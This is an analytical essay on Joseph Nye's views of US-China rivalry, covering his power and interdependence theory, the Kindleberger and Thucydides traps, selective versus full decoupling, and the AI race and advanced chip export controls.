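# Joseph Nye on artificial intelligence and technology competition between the United States and China

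## Nye's view of power and the two traps he described in 2017

Joseph Nye (1937–2025) was an American political scientist at Harvard University who spent much of his last decade writing about how the United States should compete with China. He is best known for the term "soft power," which he introduced in 1990 to describe a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction instead of force or payment. From 1977 to 1979 he was the State Department official responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under President Clinton he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments, and in 1994–95 he was the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with Asian security. The Clinton administration published a strategy for East Asia in 1995, and Nye later recalled in *The Rise of China* that the plan was to reaffirm the alliance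 with Japan before trying to bring China into the World Trade Organization. Outside government he co-chaired the Aspen Strategy Group, a forum for American officials and foreign policy scholars.

Over the years, Nye devoted more of his writing on China to AI and computer chips. He fitted them into ideas about power he had developed decades earlier and into his January 2017 warning about two historical traps.

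### Power and interdependence

Nye began with the dictionary definition of power as the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. In the 1990 article on soft power, which he reprinted in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023), he pointed out that politicians usually measure power by the resources they expect to produce it, such as population, territory, economic size and armed forces. Nye judged power by whether others changed their behavior, and a country with plenty of these resources can still fail to make them do so. He also distinguished power over other countries from power over outcomes. The United States might have leverage over a particular government and still be unable to bring about the result it wants in the world as a whole.

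The other half of Nye's thinking came from his work with the political scientist Robert Keohane in the 1970s, especially their book *Power and Interdependence*. Two countries are interdependent when what happens in each has costly effects in the other. Keohane and Nye saw that this tie becomes a source of power when it is lopsided. They defined a country's vulnerability as how much it would still suffer from a broken tie after it had time to adjust, such as by finding other suppliers. When vulnerability is asymmetric, the less vulnerable country can credibly threaten to cut the tie. For example, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026) writes in *Europe, the US, and China* that Canada has more to lose than the United States from a rupture in their trade, so one can expect the United States to use its size to coerce Canada.

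Nye saw no such clear imbalance between the United States and China. Early in 2020, he wrote that China could sell off its large holdings of dollars, which might cripple the American economy but would do about the same to China's. He thought the relationship had too many symmetries of this kind to give either side much leverage, though he added that a more radical break between the two economies might change that.

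### The Kindleberger Trap

In *The Kindleberger Trap*, Nye (2017) warned Donald Trump, eleven days before his first inauguration, of two opposite dangers: a China that seems too strong and a China that seems too weak. The essay, published by the commentary service Project Syndicate, is about China policy in general and does not discuss AI. Most of what was new in it concerned the second danger.

That danger concerns public goods, which benefit everyone and from which nobody can be excluded. Within a country, the government provides public goods such as policing. There is no world government to provide a stable climate, financial stability or freedom of the seas, so in Nye's account coalitions led by the largest powers provide them. He thought that large countries, unlike small ones, have a reason to do this.

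Suppose, for example, that a measure costs 10 and produces benefits worth 60 across the world. A country that receives 25 percent of the benefits gains 15, so it comes out 5 ahead even if it pays the full cost. A country that receives 1 percent gains only 0.6 and would lose 9.4 by paying, so it does better to free ride on whatever others provide. A country has reason to pay alone only if its share of the benefits is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is 10/60, or about 17 percent.

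Suppose power then shifts, so that the old leader's share falls from 25 percent to 15 and a newcomer's rises to 15. Each would gain 9 from a measure that costs 10, so neither would pay for it alone, and the world would lose a benefit of 60. They could still split the cost, each paying 5 to gain 9, but they would have to agree to do so first.

Nye named the trap after Charles Kindleberger, an economist who helped design the Marshall Plan and later taught at MIT. Kindleberger blamed the disasters of the 1930s on the failure of the United States to take over Britain's role after replacing it as the largest power. In his theory, as the economist Chi Hung Kwan explains in *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap*, a leading power keeps its markets open, steadies flows of capital, lends in a crisis when nobody else will, preserves the value of currencies and coordinates economic policy among governments.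 Kwan writes that after the First World War Britain could no longer do these things and the United States chose not to. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations. In 1930 Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley tariffs, other countries retaliated, and world trade shrank. Governments left the gold standard one after another and competed to devalue their currencies, and the world economy broke up into blocs.

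This history only partly fits Nye's reasoning about size. The United States of 1930 was large enough to gain from leading, so by his logic it should have provided public goods. He called the country isolationist, which describes its choice more than it explains it. A large country has a reason to provide public goods, but its politics can override that reason.

In 2017 Nye asked whether a stronger China would behave as the United States had. He found China's record mixed. It had a veto in the UN Security Council, had become the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping, and had taken part in UN programs on Ebola and climate change. It had also gained a great deal from the World Trade Organization, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2015 it launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which some people saw as a rival to the World Bank, but Nye noted that the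 new bank followed international rules and cooperated with the World Bank. In 2016, however, China refused to accept an international tribunal's ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Nye concluded that China wanted more influence within the existing order and was not trying to overthrow it. He worried that American pressure and isolation might turn it into a disruptive free rider.

### The Thucydides Trap

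The opposite danger was already known as the Thucydides Trap. The historian Thucydides blamed the war that broke out between Athens and Sparta in 431 BC on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, built a general warning on this passage, first in a 2015 article and then in *Destined for War*. The think tank Defense Priorities (2022) described the book as the most widely discussed contemporary work to use Thucydides as a guide to grand strategy. Allison counted 16 cases since 1500 in which a rising power confronted an established one, and found that 12 of them ended in a major war.

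Nye did not trust the count because it is unclear what qualifies as a case. In the nineteenth century Britain was the dominant power and let Prussia build a German empire in the middle of Europe, then fought that empire in 1914. This could be one case or two. The objection alone matters little, since adding one peaceful case would lower the share of wars only from 12 in 16 (75 percent) to 12 in 17 (71 percent). War would become the less common outcome only if more than eight peaceful cases were missing from the list. Two scholars whom Nye cited in 2020 went further. Michael Beckley argued that theories of this kind contain many false positives and false negatives, and Kori Schake argued that history contains only one real case, the passage from British to American dominance, which would make a percentage meaningless.

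Nye also doubted that the First World War fits the pattern. Germany's rise worried Britain, but Germany itself feared Russia's growing power, and a declining Austria-Hungary feared Slavic nationalism. He also thought the comparison with the present was weak because the gap between the United States and China was much wider than the gap between Britain and Germany in 1914. He supported this in a later essay in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition*, where he wrote that Germany had already passed Britain in industrial production by 1900.

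Nye's last objection concerned the Greek case itself. The Yale historian Donald Kagan argued that Athenian power was not growing in the years before 431 BC. It had grown earlier in the century and led to a first war, but after a truce the balance of power began to stabilize. Athenian policy mistakes then persuaded the Spartans that another war might be worth the risk. Nye wrote that Kagan "has shown" this, which is too strong because historians have long disputed it. But Nye's objection requires only that leaders had choices and made bad ones. After Nye died on May 6, 2025, a group of younger scholars who had known him recalled in a tribute in The Wire China that he had repeatedly warned them against determinism and relying too heavily on historical analogy.

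However, he never dismissed Allison's worry. Nye (2020) wrote in *Perspectives for a China Strategy* that the cases and numbers were in dispute but the metaphor was still a useful warning. In his reading, Thucydides' explanation has two parts, the rise of one power and the fear in the other, and most readers look only at the rise. He thought American policy could not stop China's economy from growing, and he agreed with the former treasury secretary Lawrence Summers that trying to stop it would hurt everyone. He thought fear was easier to control, because Americans could refuse to exaggerate Chinese strength. If they failed to, the prophecy might fulfill itself.

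Nye noted in 2017 that Xi Jinping had cited the Thucydides Trap, and Xi has continued to do so. He raised it with Trump in May 2026 (de Guzman, 2026, *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap.'*). On a visit to Washington that September, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*).

### How large the gap is

Nye's advice about fear depends on how strong China is. In late 2018 he put its gross domestic product (GDP), measured in dollars, at three-fifths of the American figure, and in 2020 at about two-thirds. The ratio has barely changed since. Kwan, using IMF data, gives 64.2 percent for 2024. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives IMF projections for 2026 of $20.7 trillion for China and $31.8 trillion for the United States, or 65 percent. On this measure, Nye was right that the United States had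 more time than Britain had with Germany.

The measure is disputed. Prices are lower in China, and economists can correct for this with purchasing power parity, which compares what each currency buys at home. By this method, China's economy has been the larger one since 2014 on the figures Nye used, or since 2017 on those Frankel cites. Nye replied that the method compares living standards rather than power, because a country pays for imported oil and jet engines at the actual exchange rate. Frankel makes the same argument against the economist Paul Krugman, who prefers purchasing power parity because exchange rates fluctuate. Frankel answers that the price surveys behind purchasing power parity are no steadier, since one of them cut the estimate of China's GDP by 40 percent. He also puts the American lead at 47 percent, but he links that number to his own post from May 2020, so it is poor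 evidence for 2026.

A harder problem is that Nye himself called GDP a very crude measure of power. China had the world's largest economy when Britain defeated it in the Opium War that began in 1839. The United States had the largest by the end of the nineteenth century but did not become central to the balance of power until the First World War. If GDP measures power so poorly, a steady ratio of 65 percent cannot settle how safe the American lead is, and a broader index suggests that the lead is shrinking. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scores countries on their overall power in Asia. In November 2026 it gave the United States 78.9 points out of 100 and put China only 5.3 points behind, the smallest gap since the index began, according to Mironov (2026), in *Разрыв между мощью США и Китая сократился до минимума*, a Russian news report.

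### Whether the world needs a single leader

Critics of the Kindleberger Trap have mostly disputed its premise that somebody has to lead. Kai He and Huiyun Feng (2020), in *International Institutions, Institutional Balancing, and Peaceful Order Transition*, argued that the worry is unwarranted because international institutions will not easily collapse when American dominance fades. Great powers compete through and over these institutions, and He and Feng think this competition, which they call institutional balancing, pushes the institutions to change and keeps them going. They would rather see balanced institutions in charge than any one country. Keohane, Nye's co-author, had argued in his 1984 book *After Hegemony* that cooperation can outlast the dominant power that established it. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, called for a larger role for alternatives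 to the major powers, whether the aim is to preserve the present order or to replace it.

Nye's position was closer to this than the critics allow, since he wrote of coalitions, not of one country acting alone. But he did think a coalition needs a leader. In 2020 he repeated that if the largest consumer of a public good does not go first, the others will free-ride and nobody will produce it. In the invented example, two countries with 15 percent each can share the cost and both gain, so a single dominant power is not strictly necessary. Each must trust the other to pay its half, though, which is difficult for rivals. Institutions can help by showing who has paid. The real disagreement is over whether that is enough when the two largest members distrust each other. He and Feng's argument is more convincing about the survival of institutions than about how much they will still deliver.

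Another criticism concerns which country would stop supporting the international order. In 2017 Nye asked whether China would become the free rider. Kai He and Huiyun Feng observed that by 2020 Trump's policies had pushed the order to the brink, while China had pledged, at least in words, to support the existing institutions. Nye had noticed this too. In June 2020 he asked whether the United States was heading for a new version of its 1930s isolationism, and he attributed part of the threat to American security to the country's own failure to adjust.

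Trump's second term has strengthened this criticism. Kwan wrote in June 2025 that the trap was becoming a reality, and the evidence came mainly from Washington: tariffs on allies as well as on China, withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and the closing of the US foreign aid agency. Kwan did not think China could fill the gap, because its economy was still smaller, its capital markets were fairly closed and its currency lagged far behind the dollar. In July 2026 the historian Robert Kagan, Donald Kagan's son, summed up the loss of America's leading role with the words "We blew it" in a conversation that Brookings published as *Will China replace America on the world stage?*

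The United States still has the largest share of the world economy at market exchange rates, but it has pulled back, as it did in the 1930s. This looks different from the power shift in the invented example, where the old leader stops paying because its share has become too small. The pullback may do harm first in finance, since lending in a crisis was central to the role Kindleberger described. In *The 'reverse Kindleberger Trap'*, Lubin (2026) warned in September that a crisis in the United States would very probably drive capital out of the country and could weaken the dollar substantially.

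## The case against full decoupling, from the 2018 trade war onward

In 2018 the Trump administration began putting tariffs on Chinese goods. *How to Think about Potentially Decoupling from China* (Wyne 2020) reports that the average American tariff on them had reached 21 percent by the fall of 2019. Officials and commentators started to ask how much of the economic relationship the United States should keep, and they called cutting these ties "decoupling." Decoupling can be selective, limited to goods and technologies that matter for security, or full. *The Folly of Decoupling From China* (Farrell and Newman 2020) reports that Trump raised the possibility of a full break in May 2020, when he told a television host that "we could cut off the whole relationship" and save $500 billion.

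Nye supported selective decoupling and opposed the full kind.

### What Nye accepted

Nye wanted to keep the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE out of America's 5G mobile networks. He thought that no Chinese company would dare to defy the Communist Party, so their equipment was a security risk whatever the companies intended. He also saw excluding them as reciprocal, because China had for years kept Google and Facebook out of its market on security grounds. Nye thought the Trump administration was right to punish China for stealing intellectual property through hacking, forcing foreign firms to hand over technology, and giving state-owned companies cheap credit. But he complained that it did so clumsily, with tariffs that hit allies as well as China. In about 2024 he told China-US Focus, in *Interview with Joseph Nye*, that limits on exports of the most security-sensitive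 semiconductors were also selective decoupling, and he did not object to them.

In *Globalization and Managing a Cooperative Rivalry* (China-US Focus, 2020), Nye distinguished restricting certain companies for security reasons from disrupting supply chains on a massive scale to do damage or gain political influence. He feared that each restriction would provoke another until both countries ended up with full protectionism. To prevent this, he wanted them to negotiate a "floor", a framework that separated the disputes they would bargain over from the areas where each could protect itself as long as it kept the harm small.

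Nye never gave a precise test for what belongs on the restricted list. In the same article he expected decoupling in technology that "directly and indirectly" affects national security, and "indirectly" could cover a large part of a modern economy. Someone who wanted a much broader break could accept Nye's principle and put more technology on the list. His case against full decoupling therefore rests mainly on its costs and risks.

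### Cost and leverage

Nye (2020), in *Power and Interdependence with China*, described two ways of judging trade between the countries. Economists tend to look at absolute gains, and by that standard both countries have done well, even if some groups within them have lost. Strategists tend to look at relative gains. If one economy grows from 100 to 150 while its rival grows from 10 to 90, both are richer, but the rival has gone from a tenth of the first economy's size to three-fifths. Vice President Mike Pence made the strategists' case in 2019 by saying that China's GDP had grown more than ninefold in 17 years.

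Relative growth does not show who would suffer more from a break, so Nye used figures compiled by Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia. In his National Interest article *The U.S.-China Relationship Is At a Crossroads*, Nye reported that the United States took 19 percent of China's exports, while China took only 8 percent of America's. By that measure, China was more than twice as exposed. But American companies had $269 billion of direct investment in China, such as factories and subsidiaries, while Chinese companies had only $145 billion in the United States. This made the Americans nearly twice as exposed on investment, since a government can punish foreign businesses on its own territory. Financial ties were larger still, at over $5 trillion, including nearly $2 trillion in Chinese listings on American stock exchanges and $1.3 trillion in US government bonds owned by the Chinese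 state. Nye concluded that the United States did not have all the leverage, and that China knew this.

The export figures also overstate China's vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense, because China adjusted quickly in the first year and a half of the tariffs. Chinese exports to the United States fell by 12.5 percent in 2019, but Wyne pointed out that China sold more to the European Union and Southeast Asia instead, and that its share of world exports was slightly higher at the end of 2019 than when the tariffs began in mid-2018. He did not think China could easily replace the American market altogether, and he expected more foreign companies to leave if the tariffs stayed. He also thought the pressure was making China work harder to do without American technology. Huawei had record sales of $122 billion in 2019, and by the end of that year it had reportedly built a phone with no American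 parts.

Nye returned to leverage in his last essay with Keohane, *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), which Foreign Affairs published in its July/August issue after his death. Keohane and Nye argue that a trade deficit can strengthen a country's bargaining position, because the country can threaten to shut out its partner's goods and the partner has fewer imports to block in return. China sold the United States about three times as much as it bought, so they thought that, on trade alone, it looked the weakest of America's main trading partners. They wrote that the imbalance gave Washington "tremendous leverage."

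This is a stronger claim than Nye's 2020 judgment that neither side had much leverage, but the two are compatible because the 2025 claim is about trade, while the 2020 one also covered money and investment. Keohane and Nye also wrote that China could retaliate by cutting off supplies of rare minerals, or by punishing American companies that operate there, such as Apple and Boeing, or American groups with political influence, such as soybean farmers. They expected each government to learn where the other was most vulnerable and to target those areas. They also thought Trump was using America's leverage badly, since countries that feel bullied will try to depend less on the United States.

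### Entanglement and deterrence

Nye's second reason was that economic ties help prevent attacks. In the classical theory, a country deters an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by making the attack likely to fail. In a February 2020 article for the Financial Times, Nye added entanglement, where a country holds back because an attack would also hurt itself. If China shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, for example, the damage to the American economy would spread to China's, and the Communist Party depends on economic growth for much of its legitimacy. He admitted that a precise attack on a minor target might do China little harm, so entanglement should deter large attacks better than small ones.

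In the Financial Times version of his main example, China's military urged the government in 2009 to sell some of the country's dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank replied that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. To illustrate with a later figure, if China held $1.3 trillion in bonds and heavy selling pushed their price down by 10 percent, it could lose up to $130 billion. Americans would also buy fewer Chinese goods, and Chinese workers would lose their jobs.

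Nye told the story differently in *The Dollar and the Dragon* (2010), which dated the proposal to February 2010 and attributed it to a group of senior officers, not to the military as a whole. The official he quoted in reply, Yi Gang of the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, said only that China bought US bonds as a market investment and did not want to "politicize" them. Nye himself added that the pain would be mutual. Fear of the cost may well have stopped China from acting on the proposal, but this earlier account is weaker evidence that it did. At most, it shows that entanglement prevented a financial attack, not that it could prevent a war.

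The standard objection to the claim that trade makes war less likely is the First World War, since Britain and Germany traded heavily and fought anyway. Nye answered that the writer Norman Angell and others had been wrong before 1914 to think that economic ties made war impossible, but right that they made it much more expensive. Most European leaders expected a short and cheap war. Nye's defense is reasonable, since one war cannot refute a claim about likelihood. But it also means that entanglement deters war only if leaders estimate the costs correctly, and they are most likely to get them wrong in a crisis.

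Trade between the United States and Japan did not prevent the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 either. Nye thought this case partly supported his argument, because the United States had embargoed exports to Japan, and Japanese leaders came to fear that their country would be strangled unless they risked an attack. Johnson and Gramer (2020) make the same comparison in *The Great Decoupling*, recalling that in 1935 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, advised Washington to leave Japan some "economic elbow-room" or expect it to carve out an empire by force.

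One can also draw the opposite lesson from Pearl Harbor. The embargo was a response to Japan's conquests in China and Indochina, so the conflict was already well under way. And if dependence on a rival is dangerous once the rival decides to exploit it, a prudent government might reduce that dependence early, while relations are still tolerable. Pearl Harbor is a good argument against suddenly cutting off a country that has no alternatives, but a much weaker one against gradual separation.

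Nye said that whether to decouple depends on what China wants. If its long-term aim were to destroy the United States, as Hitler's Germany might have wished to, the less interdependence the better, but he did not believe this was its aim. *Symbiosis and Strife*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, makes the related point that Americans clearly saw the Soviet Union as an adversary but lack the clarity about China that would make a broad break desirable.

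### Chokepoints

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that theories of interdependence, including Keohane and Nye's, have focused too much on pairs of countries and how much each needs the other. Money, data and goods travel through networks, which tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone whose transactions pass through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

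A government's laws and institutions, as well as the network, determine which of these it can use. They studied the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers and found that the United States and its allies could do both if they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could gather information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order that other countries be excluded. The United States had the same large market and strong military in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

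Farrell and Newman cite Nye's idea of entanglement as an example of the view they oppose. Nye and Keohane had accepted that the United States looked like a hub, but they expected other hubs to develop and the imbalance to shrink, whereas Farrell and Newman expect it to last. If they are right, Nye's export and investment figures leave out some of the most useful leverage, because a product can be a tiny share of trade and still be impossible to replace. *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) describes the American controls on advanced chips, which exploit a chokepoint of this kind.

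In the fall of 2025, China then announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for semiconductors, electric car batteries and missile guidance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had "pointed a bazooka" at the industrial base of the free world, as quoted in The Signal's *An age of coercion* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already said in June that China had "cornered the market," a remark Farrell discusses in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Farrell and Newman wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, that the United States was discovering what it is like to have others do to it what it had done to them.

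These controls expose a gap in the argument that a trade deficit brings leverage. A surplus country may have few imports to block, but it can withhold exports. Keohane and Nye mentioned rare minerals only as one item in a list. Edward Fishman, also writing in Foreign Affairs, explains why these minerals matter much more than soybeans or tariffs. A country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. By that standard, a country that buys 19 percent of China's exports is an important customer but does not control a chokepoint.

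The rare earth episode supports Nye's broader view that the United States and China have leverage over each other, though it worked through a mechanism he had underrated. It also strengthens the case for selective decoupling, since the obvious response is to find other suppliers of the few things that only China provides. Farrell and Newman do not recommend going further, and in 2020 they called a full break with China both impossible and perilous.

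### Allies, climate and disease

Nye's third reason was that few allies would follow the United States in decoupling, as he wrote in the Wall Street Journal in December 2020. Earlier that year he had noted that China was the largest trading partner of nearly one hundred countries, compared with 57 for the United States. If only the United States decouples, Chinese companies can still sell to the rest of the world, while American companies lose customers to European and Japanese competitors.

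The campaign against Huawei was an early test of whether allies would follow Washington. The Trump administration threatened to share less intelligence with allies that let the company into their 5G networks. Britain gave Huawei a limited role anyway in January 2020, but reversed that decision in July. The episode suggests that allies may follow on a narrow security question, given time and pressure, which fits Nye's preference for selective measures. Japan, one of America's closest allies, was strengthening its military ties with Washington while discussing a free-trade agreement with China and South Korea.

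China's own conduct may now be doing more to change minds. The Signal reports that after the rare earth controls, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed its member companies, and one in three said they were looking to move their sourcing elsewhere.

Finally, Nye argued that no government can decouple from climate change or infectious disease, which obey "the laws of physics, not politics." China and the United States together produced about 40 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so neither could solve the problem alone. This is true, but it is a weaker argument for keeping trade than it looks, because countries can evidently work together on disease without buying each other's goods. Nye's own example was the campaign to eradicate smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while trading almost nothing with each other. He could fairly claim,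 however, that a hostile economic break would make such cooperation harder to arrange.

In *US-China Competition*, an article for The ASEAN Post, Nye combined these arguments by comparing the rivalry to three-dimensional chess. The United States had played the Soviet Union on one board, the military one. It also plays China on an economic board and on a transnational board, which covers problems such as pandemics that cross borders regardless of what governments want. Power is distributed differently on each board. The United States has the stronger military, China is a much closer rival in trade, and neither controls the climate. Players can also respond on one board to a move on another, as the Chinese officers did in proposing to answer an arms sale by selling bonds. Nye warned that a country that watches only the military board will lose on the others.

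### How far the two economies have separated

Wyne reports that Chinese direct investment in the United States dropped by nearly 90 percent between 2016 and 2018. Most of that drop therefore came before the tariffs had been in force for long. By 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank, the two countries were already selectively reducing their dependence on each other, especially in technology.

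Trade in general has held up better. Nye put it at over half a trillion dollars a year in December 2018, and Keohane and Nye still put it at more than half a trillion in 2025. At their three-to-one ratio of Chinese to American exports, that would mean roughly $375 billion in Chinese sales to the United States and $125 billion in American sales to China. Prices had risen by about a quarter since 2018, so an unchanged dollar figure means a real decline. The 2025 figure is also too early to reflect the full effect of the tariffs Trump announced that April. Still, seven years after the trade war began, the two countries had cut back sharply on investment and sensitive technology but kept most of their ordinary trade. In June 2025, with tariffs and mineral supplies both in dispute, Washington announced a "framework deal" with China.

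## The AI race and chip export controls

Advanced chips were the clearest case of the selective decoupling that Nye accepted. They grew more important in his thinking because he changed his view of what a country needs to lead in AI between 2019 and 2024.

### From data to chips

In *The Rise of China*, written in 2019, Nye took seriously China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He thought China might succeed because it had enormous amounts of data and few privacy rules limiting its use, and because progress in machine learning would require trained engineers more than cutting-edge scientists. He called data the "new oil" and wrote that China was "poised to become the Saudi Arabia of big data." He considered China's gains in machine learning especially significant because it is a general-purpose technology, one that changes many fields at once.

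Nye attributed this forecast to "some experts," but he cites only one in his footnote, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China and published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. About two years later, Nye repeated the three reasons almost word for word in *The ASEAN Post*.

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher on Chinese AI at Oxford, doubted all three. In an interview with Vanian (2019), *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Ding argued that people rarely compared China's strengths with those of other countries. For example, China had a database of over one billion faces, but the FBI had one of over 640 million. Ding said that Chinese consumers did care how companies handled their data, and that Westerners confused this with privacy from the government. He added that there was no standard way to count AI specialists, and that some Chinese workers who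 claimed the title might have only technical certificates. He worried that exaggerating China's strength would lead the United States into bad policy, as Nye worried that fear would.

In August 2024, Arab News published Nye's column *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, which he wrote after the Aspen Strategy Group devoted its summer meeting to AI. He now listed three key resources: data to train the models, engineers to develop the algorithms, and computing power to run them. He had not listed computing power in 2019. He still thought China was strong in data and engineers, though he added that ideology constrained some of its datasets. He considered it furthest behind in the advanced chips that provide computing power.

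Nye gave no reason for the change, but AI had developed since Lee wrote about it. Lee wrote mostly about products such as face recognition and online recommendations, which improve with more user data. By 2024 the leading systems were large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text, much of it public, using many thousands of advanced chips.

Nye also reported a consensus among the experts at Aspen that China was "a year or two behind" the United States, but he gave no estimate of his own. By late 2026 the gap was smaller. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind in performance, the lowest figure on record. A percentage cannot be converted into months, and scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for the best models. But even Ahmed (2026), in a pessimistic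 article titled *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of only up to nine months, which is still below the low end of the Aspen estimate.

Chips may still matter even if the gap between American and Chinese models is small. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what China's developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they can do with help from the United States. Some of that help comes through smuggled chips and some through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Even if China is close behind today, it could fall further behind if it lost these sources.

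### What the United States restricted in October 2022

The Biden administration announced its main chip controls in October 2022. They covered both AI chips and the means of making advanced chips.

The rule required a license to sell an AI chip to China if the chip reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a the speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips working together. The A100, made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it transferred 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. Nvidia then offered China the A800, which computed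 just as fast but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second.

The rest of the controls targeted Chinese chip factories. Paul Triolo explains in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the United States restricted tools for factories making more advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer generations). The rules also restricted Americans from working in these factories, so American companies had to withdraw their staff.

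The United States could not impose these controls alone, because the most important machine comes from the Netherlands. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China. ASML also makes older "immersion" machines that use 193-nanometer light. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with these by printing each layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. The Netherlands began to restrict exports of the better immersion machines in 2023, after American pressure.

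### What Nye said about the controls

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and open trade in the rest. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, traced the idea back to Robert Gates, defense secretary under President Obama, who wanted to shorten a list of controls that had grown too long.

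Nye supported the idea from the start. In December 2022, two months after the controls came out, he wrote in the preface to *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* that the United States could decouple where advanced chips with both civilian and military uses posed a security risk. He quoted Sullivan's metaphor with approval in his interview with Chau for China-US Focus, which probably dates from around the start of 2024, since Chau mentions the 45th anniversary of diplomatic relations, which fell on January 1 of that year. In April 2024, he told Josephine Ma in *‘Very bad idea’*, an interview for the South China Morning Post, that he thought a full-scale trade war was unlikely. In his column that August, he noted that the controls limited China's access to chips and lithography machines, but he did not say whether they should be tighter or looser.

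Nye was no more precise about chips than about decoupling in general. He did not name a performance limit, a generation of chips or a type of machine. The term "dual use" does not settle which chips to restrict, because almost any advanced chip has both civilian and military uses. Kristen Silverberg of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, raised this problem on a panel with Nye in July 2023, which the Aspen Security Forum published as *The China Challenge*. She said the administration still needed "limiting principles" to decide which technologies to restrict. Nye did not propose any, and spoke instead about the aim of the whole policy. He thought it should be to manage a long competition, not to defeat China as the United States had defeated the Soviet Union.

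### Research, immigration and alliances

Nye may have left the boundary vague because he did not expect export controls to decide the contest. In 2019 he wrote that America's response would depend more on improvements at home than on sanctions. The United States had 16 of the world's top 20 universities in a Shanghai ranking, and China had none. But China was investing heavily in research, and Nye wanted the United States to spend more too. He quoted John Deutch, a former provost of MIT, who thought China would make little progress in closing the innovation gap if the United States lived up to its potential, and Nye stressed that condition.

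Nye put equal weight on immigration. He once asked Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, why he did not think China would overtake the United States. Lee answered that America could draw on the talents of the whole world, while China's ethnic nationalism prevented it from doing so. In The ASEAN Post, Nye pointed to the many Silicon Valley companies with Asian founders or chief executives. He admitted that people who came to study or work could take technology home with them, but he thought that technology "inevitably spreads" with time and travel. Keeping these people out would mean giving up a lasting advantage to delay a loss that was coming regardless. The same reasoning implies that chip controls can delay China's access to a technology but cannot prevent it permanently.

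Nye thought alliances mattered even more than technology. He wrote that if the democracies worked together, they would have a larger economy than China's well into this century. At Aspen in 2023, he criticized both Trump and Biden for staying out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. His reason was that most Asian governments wanted American protection without losing the Chinese market.

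Nye's priorities are sensible, but they are not a real alternative to controls. The chip controls work only because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate, so the controls erode some of the goodwill that Nye wanted to preserve. The supply of engineers is also less decisive than he suggested in 2019. Triolo notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model, while OpenAI had more than 1,000 research staff.

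### Whether the controls waste leverage

Some critics thought even the 2022 controls went too far. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarized their argument in *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023). The critics argued that China's need for American chips gave Washington a threat it could use later, and that the threat would become more valuable as AI became more important. In their view, by cutting China off at once, the United States gave up that threat and pushed China to make its own chips. This is close to Keohane and Nye's theory, in which the less vulnerable country gains power from being able to cut a tie, but the other country starts to adjust once the tie is cut.

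Triolo, a technology policy consultant, makes the case more broadly. He writes that every Chinese factory that cannot buy American tools becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to test and improve theirs, and that some of these toolmakers now compete with American companies abroad. Memory factories have especially helped these toolmakers, because memory chips are easier to make than processors and do not require the most advanced lithography. Triolo also writes that AI chips from Huawei and several younger companies, such as Moore Threads and Biren, are becoming more competitive. He blames the controls for provoking China's restrictions on rare earths.

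But Triolo's evidence that China can make better chips does not show that it can make enough of them. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, is also skeptical of the controls, but it cites reports that Chinese chipmakers lacked equipment, faced severe bottlenecks and produced limited numbers of usable chips. China already wanted to make its own chips before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of its effort to do so.

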